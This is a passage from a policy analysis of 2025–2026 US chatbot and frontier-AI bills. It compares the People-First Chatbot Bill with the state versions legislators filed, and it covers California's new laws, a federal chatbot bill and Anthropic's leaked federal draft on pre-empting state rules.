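| Fines | 10% of the model's cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Weakened |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, including near misses | 15 days, mostly after actual harm | 72 hours, for the same events as California | 72 hours, for the same events as California | Weakened; deadline returned in New York and Illinois |
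| Whistleblowers | Employees | Employees who work on safety risks | No section on them | Employees who work on safety risks | Weakened; dropped in New York |

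## 2025–2026: Chatbot bills, a ballot measure and the drafts before Congress

Campaign groups supplied the text of California's frontier AI bills, and companies asked for cuts. Since then, companies have also begun proposing complete texts of their own. In January 2026, three campaign groups offered every state a model bill on chatbots. In California, OpenAI answered a charity's ballot initiative with a competing one. In Washington, Anthropic circulated a draft federal law that would cancel some state rules on frontier developers.

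### The People-First Chatbot Bill

The Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, released their model chatbot bill on 22 January 2026. They offered it because "so many weak and unproductive chatbot proposals" were circulating, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). More than 70 organisations endorsed it, including a nurses' union, Oxfam America, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and several groups founded by parents.

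*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) takes its wording from existing laws and bills wherever possible. It puts brackets around the details each state would have to choose, such as the age below which a parent must consent, and lists its authors' email addresses for legislators who want help. The borrowed wording makes the bill's influence harder to trace, because another chatbot bill with the same phrases may have taken them from the same older law.

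The model bill covers any automated system that simulates conversation, and anyone who makes one available to the public. Companies couldn't sell people's chats or use them to choose or tailor advertisements. They couldn't train a model on a child's chats, or on an adult's without consent. They also couldn't charge more or offer a worse service to people who refused. Police and other public bodies would need a wiretap warrant to get chat records from a company.

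A chatbot would have to tell users that it isn't human before its first answer, every hour after that, and whenever they asked. It couldn't imply that its advice came from a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional. Companies would also have to check their chatbots every month for risks to users and reduce those risks, using measures that the state's attorney general would set. The bill doesn't specify what the checks should measure, so this duty depends heavily on the attorney general.

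### Liability and the right to sue

The most demanding clause makes a company strictly liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, which means the company is liable even if it took all reasonable care. In an ordinary product case, the injured person usually has to show that the product was defective. This clause doesn't mention defects, so the main dispute would be over whether the chatbot caused the injury. That could still be very hard to prove, for instance when someone who was already depressed talked to a chatbot for months before attempting suicide.

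A separate clause lets users sue over breaches of the privacy and notice rules without proving any loss. They could claim $5,000 for each privacy violation, or their actual losses if those were higher, and further damages if the company had acted recklessly and knowingly. For breaches of the notice rules, each user could claim at most $5,000 in total, however many breaches there were.

The cap stops notice claims from multiplying, as claims did under the Illinois biometric law before its amendment. But the privacy clause still sets damages "per violation" without defining a violation. If a company used one person's chats to select 100 advertisements, a court might count one violation or 100, and the damages would be $5,000 or $500,000. Companies would probably dispute this phrase in any state that adopted it.

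The model also states that a breach "constitutes an injury in fact", to counter the defence Six Flags tried in Illinois, that nobody had been hurt. This wording should help in state courts, but federal judges decide for themselves whether an injury is real enough for them to hear a case.

Industry groups had recently sued to block other technology safety laws, and the drafters say they wrote the model law to survive such a challenge. The main danger is that a company could argue that restricting a chatbot's answers violates the First Amendment. Most of the model law regulates how companies handle data and who pays for injuries, and leaves chatbots free to discuss any subject. The required notice is purely factual, and courts tend to treat requirements to state facts more leniently than bans on speech. If a court struck down one clause, another would keep the rest in force.

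### What changed in June

The groups published a revised version in June 2026. Winters and colleagues explain that its main addition is a set of safety requirements for minors. If a company knows or should know that a user is under 18, it must disable any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of compulsive use, emotional dependence or a "covered harm". A covered harm is death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency that needs urgent treatment. Emotional dependence includes relying on the chatbot as a main source of emotional support.

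The new duty is more specific than anything in the January text, but it protects adults less. The January version required companies to reduce risks of harm to all users, whereas the June version requires them to assess the three risks for everyone but to remove dangerous features only for minors. A company that found its chatbot was making some adults dependent would have to publish the finding but could leave the feature on, though it would still be liable for any injuries.

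| | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Monthly, for any harm | For three named risks, with no set interval |
| Publication | Monthly | At least quarterly |
| Reducing risks | For all users | Dangerous features disabled for minors |
| Profiling | Limits on inferring personality and behaviour | Limits on inferring emotions and vulnerabilities |
| Keeping chats | Up to 10 years | Up to 5 years |
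| Users' access | Their own chats | Their chats and personal data |

The narrower rule on profiling would let a company classify a user as impatient or well organised, for example, provided it didn't infer emotional traits. The clauses on liability and the right to sue stayed the same. But the right to claim $5,000 covers only the privacy and notice rules, not the new duty to disable features. Only public officials could enforce that duty until a child had been injured, after which a parent could also sue under the liability clause.

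### Seven states, and one copied mistake

By July 2026, legislators in Arizona, Illinois, Kansas, Louisiana, Maryland, South Carolina and Vermont had introduced versions of the model, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026). These bills were based on the January text, which predates the new protections for minors.

Vermont was the quickest. BillTrack50 (2026) dates its bill to 27 January, five days after the launch, so the sponsor had probably seen the model in advance. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the regulation of chatbots* (2026) copies the model almost word for word, including the strict liability clause and the $5,000 damages. Its statement of purpose mentions privacy, notices and access to data but omits those two clauses, which would worry companies most. The Louisiana Legislature's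 *HB 791 Original* (2026), a summary of that state's bill as filed, also follows nearly the whole model.

Arizona's bill keeps the model's structure but rewords many of its sentences, which introduced an error in the liability clause. The model makes a company liable "even if" it exercised all reasonable care. The Arizona Legislature's *chatbot regulations; personal data; requirements* (2026) makes a company liable if it exercised all reasonable care, or if it didn't supply the chatbot directly to the user. Under a literal reading, a careful company would have to pay for an injury, while a careless one that supplied the chatbot directly would not be liable under the clause. A court would probably try to avoid that absurd result, but a company's lawyers would have an easy opening argument.

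The South Carolina General Assembly's *Chatbot Protection Act* (2026) contains the same mistake. Its sponsors almost certainly worked from Arizona's bill, or from an unpublished text behind both, and not directly from the model. Two smaller errors support this. Arizona's bill says a company must ensure that "the use of the chatbot provider's does not cause injury", with the word "chatbot" missing after "provider's". South Carolina's version removes the possessive, which fixes the grammar but requires a company to ensure that the use of the *provider* doesn't injure anyone. South Carolina's bill also uses the term "chapter" for itself throughout, except in one definition, which has "this article", the term used in Arizona.

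EPIC (2026) confirmed that the South Carolina bill was based on its model. Reusing text from one state in another saves work, but perhaps nobody will check it against the original. A group that offers a model bill therefore needs to read every version that legislators file, including those it didn't help write.

Some of Arizona's other changes look deliberate, and South Carolina copied those too. Companies could train on children's chats with a parent's consent, which the model bill forbids. Users could claim "not more than" $5,000 per violation instead of a fixed $5,000, so a judge could award much less. This clause also no longer let users claim their actual losses instead. But the cap on notice claims was gone too, so a user who did not receive 200 required reminders could in theory ask for $1 million.

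### Maryland and Illinois cut more

The Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026) rewrites the model more thoroughly. It divides duties between the developer that builds a chatbot and the operator that offers it to the public. Only children under 13 would need a parent's consent, and teenagers could agree to the use of their own chats for training. It drops the warrant rule and the $5,000 damages. People could still sue for their losses, and a court could add as much as three times that amount if the company knowingly broke the law.

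Maryland's bill is stricter in other ways. It requires a permanent on-screen warning as well as the hourly one. It also bars operators from offering a chatbot *capable* of giving advice that legally requires a licence, whereas the model bill only bars a chatbot from implying that it has a licence. Operators of general-purpose chatbots would find Maryland's rule difficult to satisfy, since almost all such chatbots can answer medical or legal questions. The rule also comes closer to regulating what a chatbot says, so it might be easier to challenge in court.

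The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), little more than a page long, kept the least of the model. It omits the privacy rules, notices and risk checks, but keeps strict liability and a right to sue for actual damages, which could cost companies more than any other part of the model. It would also work without rules from the attorney general.

### Why none had passed by August

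The South Carolina bill seems to have come closest. Three of its four sponsors were Republicans, according to LegiScan's *SC S0896* (2026). One of them, Matt Leber, told a hearing in April that it contained "very light guardrails", Charleston City Paper reported. Supporters planned to combine it with a second bill, which would have kept minors away from chatbot features designed to prolong use. A Senate committee approved an amended version on 6 May, eight days before the session ended.

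By August 2026, none of the seven bills based on the model had passed a chamber. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) was following 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. It lists 27 of that year's state bills as having passed at least one chamber, 11 of which had become law. At the same rates, about two of the seven bills would have passed a chamber and perhaps one would have become law. With so few bills, a result this poor would happen by chance about one time in ten, so it suggests that the model was harder to pass than the average chatbot bill but doesn't prove it.

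Legislators in Arizona and Maryland preferred other chatbot bills. Arizona's legislature passed one, which the governor vetoed. In Maryland, H.B. 952 passed one chamber but later died. Before that chamber voted, EPIC had told legislators that without major changes the bill would be "unworkable, ineffective" and likely to provoke an expensive First Amendment case.

Gluck and Fryc list 16 enacted laws, including five from 2025, and 14 of the 16 require companies to tell users that a chatbot isn't human. Legislators in both parties evidently find this requirement easy to support, and it costs companies almost nothing. The groups' model includes the same requirement, but New York and Maine had adopted versions of it before the model existed, so the groups can't take credit for it.

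The model's liability clause attracted much more opposition. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and an association of insurers as opponents of the companion to Maryland's bill. Insurers rarely get involved in fights over AI bills, but they would pay many of the claims.

CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, objected to the product liability and right-to-sue provisions of South Carolina's bill in its *SC SB 896 Comments* (2026). It also complained that the definition of a chatbot would cover tutors, research assistants and customer service bots, whatever the size of the company, and that companies can't easily tell whether a user is a child.

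The point about size is fair. A bakery with a bot that answers questions about opening hours would have to assess it every month and publish the results, just as OpenAI would for ChatGPT. Exempting small firms, or bots limited to one narrow task, would fix this without weakening the rules for the products that have hurt people. The objection to strict liability is weaker for the bakery, because its bot is unlikely to injure anyone. The cost could be very large for a company whose chatbot talks to millions of people about their problems, which is why the campaigners want the clause and the companies oppose it.

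### Two chatbot bills in California

In 2025, California passed SB 243, its first law on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. The law requires operators to disclose that the chatbot isn't human and to remind minors every three hours. The legislature changed the bill so much in the final weeks that some of its backers withdrew support. Governor Newsom signed it but vetoed AB 1064, which would have placed tighter limits on offering companion chatbots to children. He feared that AB 1064 could amount to a ban on minors using them.

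Common Sense Media, a charity that reviews films, games and apps for families, then proposed a ballot initiative on children and AI. OpenAI responded by proposing its own measure, whereas in 2018 technology companies had responded to a privacy initiative with an opposition fund and then a compromise bill.

Proposing a competing measure can protect a company from a ballot measure more effectively than advertising against it. In California, if voters approve two conflicting measures, the one with more votes prevails. Suppose 55% of voters approved a charity's measure and 58% approved a company's milder one. The company's rules would apply wherever the two conflicted, even though a majority had also voted for the stricter version. Voters who want children to be safer may well vote for both.

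Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their ballot measures in early 2026. Common Sense Media no longer had to fight a much richer opponent, but it needed a text that OpenAI could accept. Unlike the 2018 initiative, a jointly written measure puts little pressure on the company that helped write it, though it may still worry that company's competitors.

### What Newsom signed in 2026

The legislature acted on children and chatbots before anyone could have voted on the merged measure. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, by Senator Steve Padilla, who had also written SB 243. The new law requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). It also lets a child who suffers "an actual harm", or the child's parent, sue the company.

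Both clauses had looked very difficult to pass in California. A year earlier, the legislature had removed audits from its law on frontier developers, and that law gave individuals no right to sue. The focus on children probably explains much of the difference, because few politicians want to defend a company against an injured child. The right to sue is also narrower than the one in the People-First Chatbot Bill. A family has to show that the child was harmed, and adults can't sue over harm to themselves.

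That right was an exception even in 2026. WilmerHale found that every other AI and privacy bill from the session left enforcement to public officials. Another new law, SB 690, took away people's right to sue over certain kinds of online tracking.

Newsom signed several other bills that bear on the clauses campaigners had lost before:

- AB 1405 and SB 813 create a state framework for recognising AI auditors. Connecticut and Virginia already had one. Official recognition should make it easier for companies to find a qualified one.
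- SB 947 stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. The state's union federation sponsored it, and the Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. The British unions' bill would have gone further, because it also covered decisions that software only supports. In California an employer may be able to comply by having a manager approve the software's choice.
- AB 1709 bans addictive features on certain online platforms for users under 16.

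The governor signed SB 947, which the union federation had backed, on 30 September, the last day for signing bills, despite the objection that its definitions were too broad. The Chamber had made much the same objection to earlier AI bills, so that objection alone can't explain why some of them failed.

### The chatbot bill reaches Congress

On 9 July 2026 two House Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, introduced the People First Chatbot Act, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans’ Privacy* (2026). Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* says the federal bill is based on the groups' draft. It includes a right to sue and a clause that leaves state laws in place. Its supporters ranged from the American Federation of Teachers to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative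 research group. Common Sense Media also endorsed it, months after partnering with OpenAI in California.

The bill started well behind competing bills. In August, Gluck and Fryc listed a children's online safety bill that included a chatbot provision and had already passed the House, and two chatbot bills that had cleared Senate committees. Any of these could become the base text for a federal chatbot law, and the groups would then have to get their clauses added as amendments.

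### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Congress also had a bill on the most capable AI models, the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic wrote a different bill and circulated it confidentially among lawmakers until Politico published it on 16 October.

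Safety campaigners had often treated Anthropic as the most sympathetic of the large developers. It had supported the final versions of California's SB 53 and Illinois's audit law. But its own draft angered many campaigners with its terms on who could check the models, when the government could block one, and what would happen to the state laws.

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the federal Commerce Department and examine developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. But they could certify themselves as qualified, because the draft set no standards or licences for them. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, writing for the news site Transformer, named this as one of two main ways the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

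Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. This seems likely if developers can choose their own evaluators, a weakness that the Illinois audit law shares. The duty to warn the government within 72 hours would be a real safeguard in a crisis, but only if the evaluator has looked hard enough to find the danger.

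### Who could stop a dangerous model

Hashim also objected that the draft made a model much harder to block. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

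California's law uses the same figures to decide which risks a company must plan for and report, while Anthropic's draft uses them to decide when the government may intervene. A high threshold is fairly harmless in California's law, since a company that has prepared for a disaster is probably better prepared for smaller accidents. In Anthropic's draft, it means the government gets no power to intervene below the threshold. If officials expected a model to help someone kill 40 people, they couldn't use the draft to stop its release.

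The word "imminent" might matter even more. Suppose testers conclude that a model has a 10% chance of helping someone make a biological weapon within two years. That is a terrible risk, but a company could argue that it isn't imminent. By the time the threat clearly was imminent, people might already have copied the model or the instructions it gave them.

There is a reasonable case for involving a judge. A government that could block models by order might use the power to punish a company it disliked or favour a competitor, and a mistaken ban could cost a developer billions of dollars. Congress could reduce these risks in other ways, such as letting officials suspend a model for a few weeks while a court reviewed the evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay in use while the government argued its case, unless the court acted quickly.

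### Pre-emption

The draft would also pre-empt state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Those three subjects make up most of the new laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois. By passing the draft, Congress could end Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

Anthropic's draft would leave child safety and civil rights laws alone, so SB 1119 should survive. The categories overlap, though. A state chatbot law that protects adults, like most of the People-First Chatbot Bill, isn't a child safety law, and a company might argue that its published risk assessments count as public disclosure. California's framework for recognising auditors could raise a similar dispute. The outcomes would depend on exact wording, which courts might take years to interpret.

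Nathan Calvin, the chief lawyer at Encode, which had co-sponsored both of California's frontier bills, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". By 20 October, four days after the leak, Anthropic had told lawmakers that the draft's wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. More precise wording could settle which state laws would survive, but it wouldn't address the objections about evaluators or blocking a model.

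The speed of that reply suggests that publication matters a great deal. The People-First Chatbot Bill was public from its first day, so companies could study every clause and oppose the bill in each state. Anthropic's draft had reached lawmakers without its critics seeing it. If a lawmaker had introduced it unchanged, campaigners would have had to amend a bill that already contained the company's definitions, without knowing at first where its clauses came from.

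### The next Congress

Bills that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections. That should help Foushee and Casar, because their party will choose the committee chairs, who usually decide which draft a committee works from.

The president can still veto a bill, and an override needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. In late September, leaders of the top AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, WilmerHale reported. A strict law is therefore unlikely to pass without some concession to industry, and the one that companies operating in every state have most reason to want is pre-emption of state laws. Campaigners could try to trade this for licensed evaluators and a workable power to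 block models. But if Congress pre-empted the state laws first and left the federal duties for later, campaigners would have much less to offer.

### Clause by clause

This table compares the January 2026 model with the bills legislators introduced. None of these bills had become law by August 2026, so the outcomes show only what each sponsor kept from the model.

| Clause | Model bill, January 2026 | Vermont | Arizona and South Carolina | Maryland | Illinois |
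|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising based on chats | Banned | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Training on minors' chats | Banned | Kept | Weakened: allowed if a parent consents | Weakened: teenagers may consent | Dropped |
| Notice that a chatbot isn't human | At the start, hourly and when asked | Kept | Kept | Kept, with a permanent warning | Dropped |
| Risk checks | Monthly | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
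| Official access to chats | Wiretap warrant needed | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Strict liability for injuries | Yes | Kept | Weakened by a drafting error | Kept | Kept |
| Right to sue | $5,000 or actual losses, whichever is higher | Kept | Weakened: up to $5,000 per violation | Weakened: no fixed sum | Weakened: actual losses only |
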